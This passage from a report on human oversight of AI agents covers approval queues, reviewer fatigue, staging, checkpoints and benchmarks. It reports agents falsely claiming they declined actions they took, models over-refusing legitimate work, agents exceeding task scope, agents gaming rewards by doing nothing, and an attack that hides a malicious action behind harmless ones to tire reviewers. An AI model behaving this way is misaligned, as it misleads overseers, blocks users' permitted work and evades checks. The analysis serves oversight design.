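Those pauses happened between requests, when people were reading results, deciding what to do next or doing something else. Approving a single tool call probably took much less time. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could separate the time a tool spent running from the delay around it, which includes any wait for permission. The median delay was 0.13 seconds, and only 1% of calls were delayed more than ten seconds. Many of those calls may have needed no approval, and people may have approved others without reading them,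 so these figures don't show that careful approval is quick.

Waiting can also increase the bill for the model. Providers briefly save the processed form of a long conversation so the model doesn't have to process it all again at each step. In the service that Chang and colleagues studied, this saved copy expired after five minutes. Using Claude Opus 4.6 prices, they estimated that reprocessing conversations after the saved copies expired made up 31.5% of the total cost. At those prices, reading one 166,721-token conversation in their data from its saved copy would cost about 8 cents, and processing it again would cost about $1.04. Six long waits would add just under $6, which matters much less to most companies than the four hours.

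### Review as a bottleneck

A reviewer may need only a few minutes for a request but take an hour to answer it, because other requests came first. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and the average time until an answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour. Suppose nine requests arrive per hour and the reviewer spends an average of six minutes on each. Then μ is 10 and the average answer takes one hour. If the reviewer spends just 30 seconds longer on each, μ falls to about 9.2 and the average answer takes more than four hours.

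*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model to study how a growing workload affects checking. Every extra minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so reviewers with a long queue have a reason to check fewer items. A company therefore can't assume reviewers will stay equally careful as its agents produce more work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the project. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

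The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human review did not become faster. After the announcement, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 mainly because more pull requests received no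 written human comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which may mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary. But this measure misses many defects, as He and colleagues point out. The finding is also less reassuring for emails, which can't be reverted the way code can.

Other evidence suggests that this company's problem is shared by others. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the period of highest use, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. The organisations may also have changed in other ways between those periods. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of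 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that public projects merged agents' pull requests slightly faster on average than people's, though the difference was negligible. Quick merges don't show that reviewers are keeping up, however. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what programmers have written about code review, cites earlier findings that most pull requests by agents receive no review at all.

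Many of those programmers argue that requiring human review only for important changes reduces delay, whereas reviewing everything increases it. The researchers present this as a claim for others to test. The claim fits the queueing model, because fewer review requests mean a shorter queue and more time for each request.

### Does removing approvals increase output?

Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Some increase is plausible because a classifier answers most permission requests immediately, so the agent can keep working. But these users chose auto mode, and people who already produced a lot of code, or whose work suited long unattended runs, may have been more likely to choose it.

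Such differences can be large. In He and colleagues' data, developers who adopted AI tools early were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted the tools. Anthropic would need to assign the modes at random to find out how much of the 25% comes from removing approvals. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful the changes were.

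Auto mode also causes delays when the classifier blocks something. Gusto, a company that uses it, reports a block in about 10% of sessions. A mistaken block causes little delay if the agent soon finds another way to do the work, but if three blocks in a row return an overnight run to manual approval, the agent may wait until morning for somebody to answer.

### Tasks that the harness refuses

POLAR, a simple veto, blocks actions that have no adequate recorded way to be undone. It helped weaker agents on airline tasks, but the largest drop in scores came in the simulated shop, where Kang and colleagues found that two of the stronger models lost more than half of their score. gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.383 to 0.173.

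Customers in the shop often wanted returns and exchanges, which POLAR treats as irreversible. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them. A more capable agent can't avoid these blocks by working more carefully, because the rule forbids what the customer asked for.

In the customer clean-up, the same rule would block all 300 emails, even if they were entirely correct, whereas an outbox would only delay them. Kang and colleagues also built a version of POLAR that asks the user to confirm a blocked action. They withheld its comparative results because their saved records conflicted with the figures they had submitted.

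The gains on airline tasks may have little to do with judging which actions can be undone. In a separate test with a small model, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline system had none, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

An agent that sends a customer's payment details to a stranger may score no worse on these measures than one that does nothing, even though only the first has harmed anyone. A company might accept a lower completion rate to avoid a few disclosures like that. To judge whether that was worthwhile, it would need to know how many of the blocked actions would have been harmful. Kang and colleagues did not have labels showing this for the 1,745 decisions that POLAR blocked.

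### Building the copies and adapters

Cordon's prototype has about 14,400 lines of code, not counting the program that tests it. To use it with another Python agent framework, programmers have to write a wrapper that intercepts tool calls. They also have to declare what each tool reads and changes, what outside effects it has, and which approvals it needs. Somebody has to update these declarations whenever a tool changes.

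This work is easier to justify for a task that the company will repeat. Suppose a programmer spends 24 hours building the staging copy, outbox and automatic checks for the clean-up, which cut the reviewer's reading from 15 hours to one. After one run, the company has spent ten more hours than it has saved, but after a second it is four hours ahead. Even for a single run, the chance to stop a bad email may be worth the extra ten hours.

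### Work that needs real answers

Some work can't be done on a copy, such as a negotiation, where the agent needs a real reply to each offer. If an agent makes eight offers to a supplier and each needs an approval that takes 40 minutes, the approvals add more than five hours. The company could approve a price range in advance and let the agent negotiate within it. That removes the waits, but nobody checks each offer, and the agent could agree to a higher price than necessary within the range.

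Repairs to a live service are more urgent. A fault may appear only when thousands of customers are using the service, so a copy with no customers can seem healthy. If an outage costs the company $500 a minute, waiting 40 minutes for approval costs $20,000, more than all the refunds in the clean-up. STRATUS avoids this wait by trying reversible repairs on the live system, but customers experience the failed attempts.

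The company can still check part of such a repair in advance. Before the agent touches the live service, it can read the logs, write the repair, and test whether the repair runs without errors on a copy of the service. A person then has to approve only the last step, and can read the proposed repair while the agent is still testing it.

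## Deciding where to stop and ask

A 40-minute wait for approval is cheap if it prevents a $20,000 mistake and expensive if it prevents a $60 one. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability *p*, the mistake costs *L*, and a reviewer who looks at the action first catches the mistake with probability *c*. If the review costs *R*, counting both the reviewer's time and the delay, the harness should stop for it when:

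*p* × *L* × *c* > *R*

For example, an action with a 0.5% chance of causing a $20,000 loss has an expected loss of $100. A $5 review prevents $60 of that loss on average if the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, but only breaks even if the reviewer catches 5%. People have performed at both levels. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, and Anthropic's testers blocked about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests.

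A rough estimate of *p*, the chance of a mistake, is often enough for the company to decide whether to review, because with a 60% catch rate the $5 review pays for itself if *p* is above roughly 1 in 2,400.

*L* includes only the loss that the review could prevent. A wrong refund costs the company at most $60. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, checking a refund saves at most 36 cents on average. The check takes half a minute, which costs 33 cents at $40 an hour, so it is barely worthwhile. Suppose an email has a 0.1% chance of disclosing another customer's payments, and each disclosure costs $5,000. With the same catch rate and review time, checking an email saves $3 on average and still costs 33 cents. The emails therefore deserve more of the reviewer's attention than the refunds, even though only the refunds pay out money.

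The rule treats each mistake as separate. If all 300 emails share a misleading sentence, reading one of them protects every customer, so that review is worth far more than the value calculated for a single email. The rule also leaves out correct actions that the reviewer rejects by mistake, which a company would have to count against the review.

### When more requests make the reviewer less careful

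The catch rate *c* may fall with each request. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a guard program that gives each action a risk score and refers every action above a threshold to a reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th request and to a fifth by the 65th, where it stays.

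Turan applied the formula to 125 actions typical of coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 83 of them needed approval or should never run. The table gives the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard refers everything |
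|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action is less safe than referring selectively, because checking harmless actions tires the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. Selective referral is safer only if the guard can at least partly distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. If every action were equally likely to be dangerous, under the formula it would be safest to ask about all of them, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous ones.

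If the harness in the clean-up requested review of each of the 300 refunds and 300 emails separately, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 26% of the mistakes, assuming the mistakes were spread evenly. The harness could instead request review of only the nine refunds that depend on accounts the agent merged. The reviewer would be fresh for all nine, so this would be safer if those refunds contained more than 26% of the mistakes.

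The simulation involved no people, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, which starts with a perfect reviewer and allows for no recovery after a break. The result that asking less can be safer follows from that assumption, and the 64% and 72% are not targets for a real company. The labels are also debatable. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous.

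An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that referred 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that referred 26% stopped every attack until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

### How often to review reversible work

The only harm from a mistaken merge on a staging copy is the work of redoing it, so a person doesn't have to approve each merge. Someone should still check the work from time to time, because the agent may spend hours building on a mistake. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young solved the similar problem of how often a computer job should save its state in case of a crash. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners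 have used the result ever since.

Let *s* be the time a review takes, *T* the working time between reviews, and *M* the average working time between mistakes. Reviews cost *s*/*T* hours for each hour of work. On average a mistake happens halfway through an interval. If the reviewer finds it at the next review and the agent redoes everything since the mistake, each mistake costs *T*/2 hours, or *T*/(2*M*) for each hour of work. The total cost is:

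*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

*T* = √(2*sM*)

If a review takes 10 minutes and the agent makes a mistake every 20 hours, the best interval between reviews is about 2.6 hours. Reviews and repeated work then add about 13% to the working time. The exact interval matters little, since reviewing every 2 hours or every 3.3 hours raises that overhead by less than half a percentage point.

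The best interval is 2.6 hours only if the reviewer finds every mistake at the next review and the harness can return to the moment just before the mistake. Young assumed instead that the operator notices a crash immediately and repeats the work since the last checkpoint, which also loses half an interval on average. If the agent has to redo the whole interval, the loss doubles and the best interval falls to √(*sM*), or about 1.8 hours. The best interval is also shorter if the reviewer misses some mistakes. If each review has a 60% chance of finding any given mistake still in the work, including old ones, the best interval is about 1.7 hours, even when the harness can return to the moment just before the mistake.

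The formula also gives an hour of the reviewer's time the same weight as an hour of the agent's. If the reviewer's time is worth ten times as much, the 2.6 hours becomes about 8.2.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that corrupt data without stopping the computer, which are closer to an agent's mistakes than crashes are. When these errors surface on their own after a delay, the delay increases the time lost to each one but hardly changes the best interval between checkpoints. It does affect which checkpoints to keep, because any checkpoint saved after the error contains it too. The paper therefore also analyses a scheme that verifies the data immediately before saving a checkpoint. A company could similarly keep the last checkpoint a reviewer approved, however many newer ones the harness has saved.

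### The value of waiting

Even when an irreversible action is worth taking, it can be better to wait. Suppose a company's agent is considering an action that would bring in $150 but has a 0.5% chance of also causing a $20,000 loss. Taking it now is worth $50 on average. If waiting a day costs $10 but reveals whether the action is a mistake, the company can go ahead only when it is safe, and waiting is worth about $139 on average.

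The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". It credits the idea to Henry (1974) and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered decisions such as whether to develop natural land. A country can develop preserved land later, but it can't undo the development if the land turns out to be more valuable wild.

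The argument for waiting requires that the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is still something to learn. If nobody will examine the merges while the emails are in the outbox, the delay only makes customers wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assume the information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. Some information, such as how customers read the emails, comes only from acting, so a trial release of ten emails is useful.

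In a long task, much of the information comes from the agent's own work. For example, the agent may merge two accounts in the morning and find in the afternoon that they paid from different cities on the same day. If a refund is still in the outbox, the harness can cancel it.

### Asking for help when a mistake is permanent

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which is unacceptable if one attempt can do permanent harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces *T* situations in turn and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so even small risks build up over a long task.

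The first result is that an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations as *T* grows is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where knowing the right action in one region reveals nothing about the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks therefore has to guess in most regions.

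They then prove that the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often, under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn if catastrophe were impossible. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Formally, using the answer from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between *x* and *x*′. The agent usually follows a learned rule, but asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering.

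*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must achieve something as well as avoid disaster, in a world where actions can permanently change what happens next. It illustrates why help is necessary with an agent that must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and cannot tell by reasoning which is which. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, and proves that such an agent cannot explore safely if every situation is far from anything familiar.

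These guarantees are too weak to determine how often an agent should ask. In the 2025 result, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent making 1,800 changes could ask about roughly 15% of them if one feature described each situation, but roughly 71% if ten did. The guarantees also compare the agent with its mentor, so they are worth little if the mentor is careless, and the models don't account for the mentor getting tired.

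Asking about unfamiliar cases is a sensible policy, but how well it works depends on what the agent treats as similar. If the agent compares only names, merging the records of two different people called John Smith looks like hundreds of earlier, correct merges. Comparing dates of birth as well would reveal that this merge is unusual.

### A guard with two stages

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, splits the decision about when to ask the user between the developer and a model (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, while scrolling a page never is, so it runs immediately. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since one button opens a menu and another places an order, so a separate language model examines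 each proposed click and decides whether to ask the user.

This leaves the model to judge only the cases that a fixed label can't settle. However, a wrong "never" label is dangerous because the action bypasses the model. The labels also cover only part of the expected-loss rule, since they record whether an action can be undone but not how likely it is to be wrong or how much harm it would do. As a result, the user has to approve a trivial upload as well as a damaging one.

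The agent can also interrupt the user with a question. Mozannar and colleagues instructed it to do so only if the request was unclear or the other agents were stuck. They settled on this wording by trying the system informally, because they had no data on the right moment to interrupt.

### How well models judge when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differed in one detail. The agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for help on the other, for instance because two records conflict or a necessary tool has failed. An agent scored on a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

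The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but stopped in only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were no more likely to refuse when a task would change something than when it only required a report. The models did worst on conflicting evidence, handling 28% of those pairs correctly, which is a bad sign for a task that consists largely of comparing customer records.

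Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs across all the tasks where the agent should have stopped, the agent acted and then said it had declined, so a reader of its final message would think that nothing had happened. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in about one in ten runs of tasks that involved changing something.

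Among the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% came after a tool had returned the information the agent needed.

All 17 models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Among those tested, newer Claude and Gemini models stopped more reliably than older ones, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models stopped less reliably even though they completed more tasks.

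*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found nearly the opposite problem. Models were given 106 written scenarios, each containing a request, the action an agent was about to take and the evidence, and were asked whether the agent should proceed. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held back 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed only 1.0% of those that should not have.

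Many of the errors involved actions that looked like a famous failure but had proper authorisation. In one scenario, based on a real scandal, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices back. In the matching scenario, the agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm that it is lawful and correct, but 24 of the 30 still held it back.

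The error rates depend on who decides the right answers and which scenarios are included. Using the majority view of three human raters instead of the benchmark's own labels raised wrongful holds to 41.1% and lowered wrongful permissions to 0.36%. Leaving out 17 scenarios in which the software had automatically added a warning lowered wrongful holds to 19.4%. Models erred towards caution in every version, though this may be because the scenarios that called for action were harder.

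The benchmarks' results most likely differ because the model has a different task in each. In SteerBench-Work, it only has to judge and is given all the evidence, whereas in AgentAbstain it has to notice a problem while trying to finish a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in AgentAbstain, but in SteerBench-Work it wrongly held back 41.1% of legitimate actions at its high reasoning setting. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models the same cases in both forms.

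*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a model's judgment of an action can change with little change in what it chooses to do. The researchers altered the internal activity of three open-weight models in ways that pushed them towards judging an action as forbidden. These alterations had little effect on which action the models preferred, at most 11% of the effect of alterations aimed at the choice itself. The models were fairly small, and the researchers measured preferences between possible actions without letting the models act. Still, a company shouldn't assume that an agent that can identify a forbidden action will avoid it.

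### Dividing the decision between the agent and the harness

The harness should control when the agent stops, because an agent that fails to recognise a problem will not stop itself. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a suitable order of checks, in which the harness first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and leaves any remaining actions for a person to decide. In the clean-up, the harness would reject any merge of an account under legal hold, allow lookups and other merges on the staging copy, and keep refunds and emails in the outbox for review.

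The agent still has a part in the decision because it reads the records and may find a problem that the rules don't cover. It should be able to request stops beyond those the harness requires, but not skip any required ones. Agents often proceed after seeing evidence against an action, so the harness should also require the agent to submit that evidence. For example, it could require both dates of birth with every proposed merge and compare them itself, even if the agent hasn't raised a doubt.

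Models allowed few unsafe actions in SteerBench-Work, so a separate model that only judges proposed actions could add another check. The harness would have to enforce that model's decisions, but it could not send every objection straight to a person. If the model wrongly held back 28% of 300 correct emails, it would produce about 84 needless requests, more than enough to exhaust the reviewer in Turan's simulation. The harness could first return each objection to the agent and ask for the missing evidence, then show the reviewer the unresolved cases together.

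## What can and cannot be checked in a long task structured this way

By the end of the clean-up, the agent has made about 5,800 tool calls, more than anyone will read. Staging and an outbox let the reviewer judge just the 1,200 merges, 300 refunds and 300 emails that are waiting to commit. This is much easier than judging everything the agent did over several hours, but the pending actions can be acceptable even if something else the agent did was not.

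Many people who use coding agents already check them this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 practitioners, 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. A list of pending changes that the harness records doesn't depend on the agent's claims.

### Two histories that look the same

Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, give a short argument about what any checker can detect. Let H be the full history of a task, including everything the agent read, decided and changed. A checker M has access to only part of it, written π_M(H). Two histories H and H′ are indistinguishable to the checker if those parts are identical:

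π_M(H) = π_M(H′)

If H breaks a rule and H′ does not, the checker cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect commit. Its decision depends only on the part of the history it has, which is the same in both cases, so it must treat them alike. Randomizing its decisions does not help, because a checker that blocks the bad history 90% of the time will also block the good one 90% of the time. A more intelligent checker would have the same problem, so the only remedy is to give the checker more of the history.

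Chen and colleagues sort existing defences by when they act and how much evidence they have. A defence may act before the agent plans anything, when the agent requests a tool, while the tool is running, just before an output leaves the system, or only afterwards. Later defences have more evidence, but the harm may already have happened by the time they act. Staging largely removes this trade-off for the effects it covers, which is how Cordon could stop harmful effects that checks on single calls had missed.

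The argument also provides a way to sort the company's rules. Some rules depend only on the pending changes and on records that the harness can look up, so a check of the pending changes can be complete regardless of how the agent arrived at them. For any other rule, the reviewer can read every pending change with perfect care and still be wrong.

### What the company can check completely

The legal hold is the clearest example, because the company can compare the proposed merges with the register of holds and catch every merge of a registered account. It can check the limits on refunds and the rule that a merged account must keep all its payments in the same way. The company can also find work that nobody asked for. In 50 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model went beyond the scope of its task. If the clean-up agent also decides to delete 30 inactive accounts,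 the list will contain 30 deletions that belong to no merge, whether or not the agent mentions them.

Even these checks miss an email that bypasses the outbox, because the pending changes look the same with or without it.

### What the pending changes leave out

No check before the commit can determine how outside systems will react to the agent's actions, because that information doesn't exist yet. Suppose all 300 refunds in the outbox are correct. When the payment company receives 300 identical refunds within an hour, its fraud system may or may not freeze the account that sent them. The outbox and the agent's history up to the commit are the same in both cases.

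**Information the agent has already read or sent.** To find out whether two people called John Smith are the same person, the agent might enter their names and addresses into a search engine. The search changes nothing in the database, so a reviewer can't detect it from the proposed merges. A reviewer could find the search in the harness's log, but only after the search company had received the addresses. Zhong and colleagues note that a leaked credential "cannot be unread", and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations in their study. Only limits on the agent's access can prevent such leaks.

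**A reviewer can miss harm that looks like part of the job.** Each merge deletes one of two accounts, so the reviewer expects to find 1,200 deletions. Some of the deleted accounts may have recorded a customer's request not to receive advertising. If the agent keeps the other account's settings, these customers will start getting advertisements they had refused. The evidence is in the pending changes, but the reviewer overlooks it because merges normally involve deletions. The agent in the YoloFS tests made the same kind of mistake when it accepted three harmful changes as routine. It would help if the harness listed the information each merge discards, instead of reporting only the deletion.

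The company told the agent to merge duplicates but not which address, phone number or spelling to keep. If the accounts in each pair differ in three such details, the agent makes 3,600 choices, almost none of which can violate the instruction because it doesn't cover them. But if the agent usually keeps the older address, hundreds of invoices may go to places where customers no longer live. The harness can make this easier to notice by grouping the choices. A reviewer who sees that the agent kept the older address in 700 merges and the newer one in 90 can correct the pattern with one decision. Grouping helps less when the agent judged each case separately and followed no pattern.

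The last gap is that the list may contain all the evidence but be too long for anyone to read.

### Reading 1,200 merges

Reading every merge takes ten hours at half a minute each. If 12 are wrong and the reviewer notices 60% of those, about five wrong merges will remain.

Reviewing a random sample of 60 merges takes only half an hour. If 1% of all the merges are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong ones is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The table shows how this chance changes with sample size, and how much more likely a reviewer is to find no wrong merges if they notice only 60% of the ones they see.

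| Merges read | Time | Chance that the sample contains no wrong merge | Chance that the reviewer notices no wrong merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 minutes | 55% | 70% |
| 150 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 22% | 40% |
| 300 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 5% | 16% |

A sample of 60 is much better at revealing widespread failure. If 5% of the merges are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. So a reviewer who checks all 60 correctly and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, though nearly 60 of the 1,200 merges could still be wrong.

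The reviewer can improve the chance of finding wrong merges by sampling where errors seem most likely. Suppose 150 of the merges combine accounts with different postcodes, and all 12 wrong merges are among them. A random sample of 60 from those 150 has only about a 0.2% chance of missing all 12. But if the agent's mistakes are unrelated to postcodes, the reviewer may learn very little from this sample, so it is worth drawing part of the sample at random from the full list.

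Sampling is a poor way to catch a single severe mistake. If one of the 300 emails discloses a stranger's payments, a random sample of 60 emails has only a 20% chance of including it. A program should therefore compare every payment mentioned in every email with the recipient's original records, and the reviewer's time is better spent on what a program can't judge.

### Releasing effects gradually

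The company can learn how people will react by committing a few effects first. Software engineers do this with a canary release, which gives a new version of a program to a small share of users before everyone else. The company could refund three of the 300 customers who are due money, then 30 more, then the remaining 267. Waiting two days after each of the first two groups would delay the last refunds by four days.

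Three customers are enough to reveal a problem that affects everyone, if somebody complains or the company asks, but they may not reveal a less common one. If a problem affects 10% of customers, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the first three will have it, and a 97% chance that at least one of the first 33 will. But if only one in five affected customers complains, the company has about a 49% chance of hearing about it from those 33.

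The harness should choose the groups at random, because the first customers in the database may all be long-standing ones with unusually tidy records. The company also needs a baseline to compare the results with. If 2% of customers normally call within any two days, three or more calls from a group of 30 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the company would have good reason to stop and find out why they called.

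Some harms will get past a gradual release however carefully the company watches:

- A rare mistake is unlikely to be in the first group. The email with a stranger's payments has a 1% chance of being among the first three, and if it is, the disclosure has already happened.
- A slow one may appear too late. A customer might not notice a wrong merge until the next monthly invoice, long after a two-day wait has ended.
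- Some problems depend on scale. Three refunds will not set off a fraud system that reacts to 300.

A company can also hold an approved effect for a fixed period, during which anyone responsible can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works like this. During the delay, the effect doesn't harm anyone outside the company, but it also doesn't draw the outside reactions that a gradual release would, so a delay can't replace one. It is useful when someone inside the company may discover a reason to cancel, such as a new legal hold or a name that an employee recognises.

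The company could also use the delay to check the merges with customers. It could write to both addresses in each pair, say that it plans to combine the accounts on Friday, and ask the customer to reply if they have only one account. A customer whose account the agent has matched with a stranger's is better placed to notice the mistake than any reviewer. The notice must not describe the other account, or it will cause the disclosure it is meant to prevent. The original instruction did not authorise sending these messages, of which there could be up to 2,400, so the company has to decide for itself whether to send them. Many customers will not read the notice, so the company can't treat silence as confirmation.

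### Grading pending changes in training

Developers can also use pending changes to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Training with real refunds would be reckless because the model has to try actions nobody anticipated. On a staging copy, a program can score the proposed changes and then discard them.

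*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a sequence of environments for training an agent that uses websites. The agent first learns from recorded examples, then from pairs of better and worse actions. Next it practises by trial and error in a sandbox with imitation services, and developers then test it in dry-run mode. The agent can take irreversible actions only in the last stage, when it acts on the live system. At that stage, limits apply to the scope and rate of its actions, and a person confirms the risky ones.

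The developers still have to decide what to score. The simplest choice is the final state, such as whether the database ends up correct. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) took runs that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench had counted as successes and had GPT-5 check them for broken policies, false statements and disregard of the user's wishes. GPT-5 found at least one such failure in 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting. The researchers then read all 131 flagged cases from the airline setting and agreed with GPT-5 in about 94% of them. The three models they tested date from 2025, so the percentages may be out of date, but scoring only the final state would still miss an agent that told the customer something untrue and left the database correct.

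An outbox covers part of this gap, because its emails are also pending effects that a program can score, but it does not cover rules about how the agent should work. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks with such rules, for example checking a precondition before acting. Agents rewarded only for finishing the task broke these rules in nearly every run, since violations did not reduce their reward. When the researchers also penalised each violation and rewarded compliance, violations almost disappeared and the agents still finished their tasks. In a separate test on command-line work, a penalty for destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, though the small model they used seldom completed those tasks with or without the penalty.

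Li and Shi also tried penalizing agents for breaking rules without rewarding them for finishing. The agents' success rate fell to zero every time, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing.

The closest experiment to training on staged changes comes from Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*. Their agent tutors students and keeps files, including a profile of what each student has mastered. In one run before training, it wrote a good handout on conditional probability and then logged a learning event, which updated the student's profile even though the student had not done any work. The researchers ran each attempt in a sandbox, saved the state after every tool call, and scored the attempt as follows:

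R = (1 − C) × (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

T is the share of required changes that the agent made, P is the share of rules about the order of steps that it followed, and J is a model's score for the quality of the teaching. C is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden change reduces the score to zero. In the clean-up, an agent that merged an account under legal hold would score zero even if it had issued 300 refunds perfectly.

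Training raised the number of fully successful runs from 92 to 145 out of 180. Runs that failed a required check on the saved state fell from 63 to 1, and runs with forbidden side effects fell from 84 to 18. The quality of the teaching hardly changed. About 94% of runs already passed on content before training, so the agent mainly learned which records to change and which to leave alone.

The agent learned to leave records alone much more easily than it learned to change the right ones. On tasks that required explaining something without touching the profile, its successes rose from 13 out of 30 to all 30. On tasks that required examining a student's history and then updating the profile selectively, it succeeded in 12 out of 30 both before and after. Merging customer accounts is much more like the second task. The researchers did not test the parts of the score separately, so it is unclear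 how much each contributed.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, obtained a similar result by reusing the decisions of a gate that checked each tool call against written rules. Yu trained the agent to prefer its own compliant runs to those in which it had attempted a forbidden call, and the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. This figure is less convincing because the same gate supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, but successful attacks on the agent, which the benchmark measured separately, also fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. In the version of the trained agent that Yu examined in detail, however, success on travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero. Travel was one of three settings, and average success on such tasks across all three was almost unchanged, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

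### When the agent learns to satisfy the check

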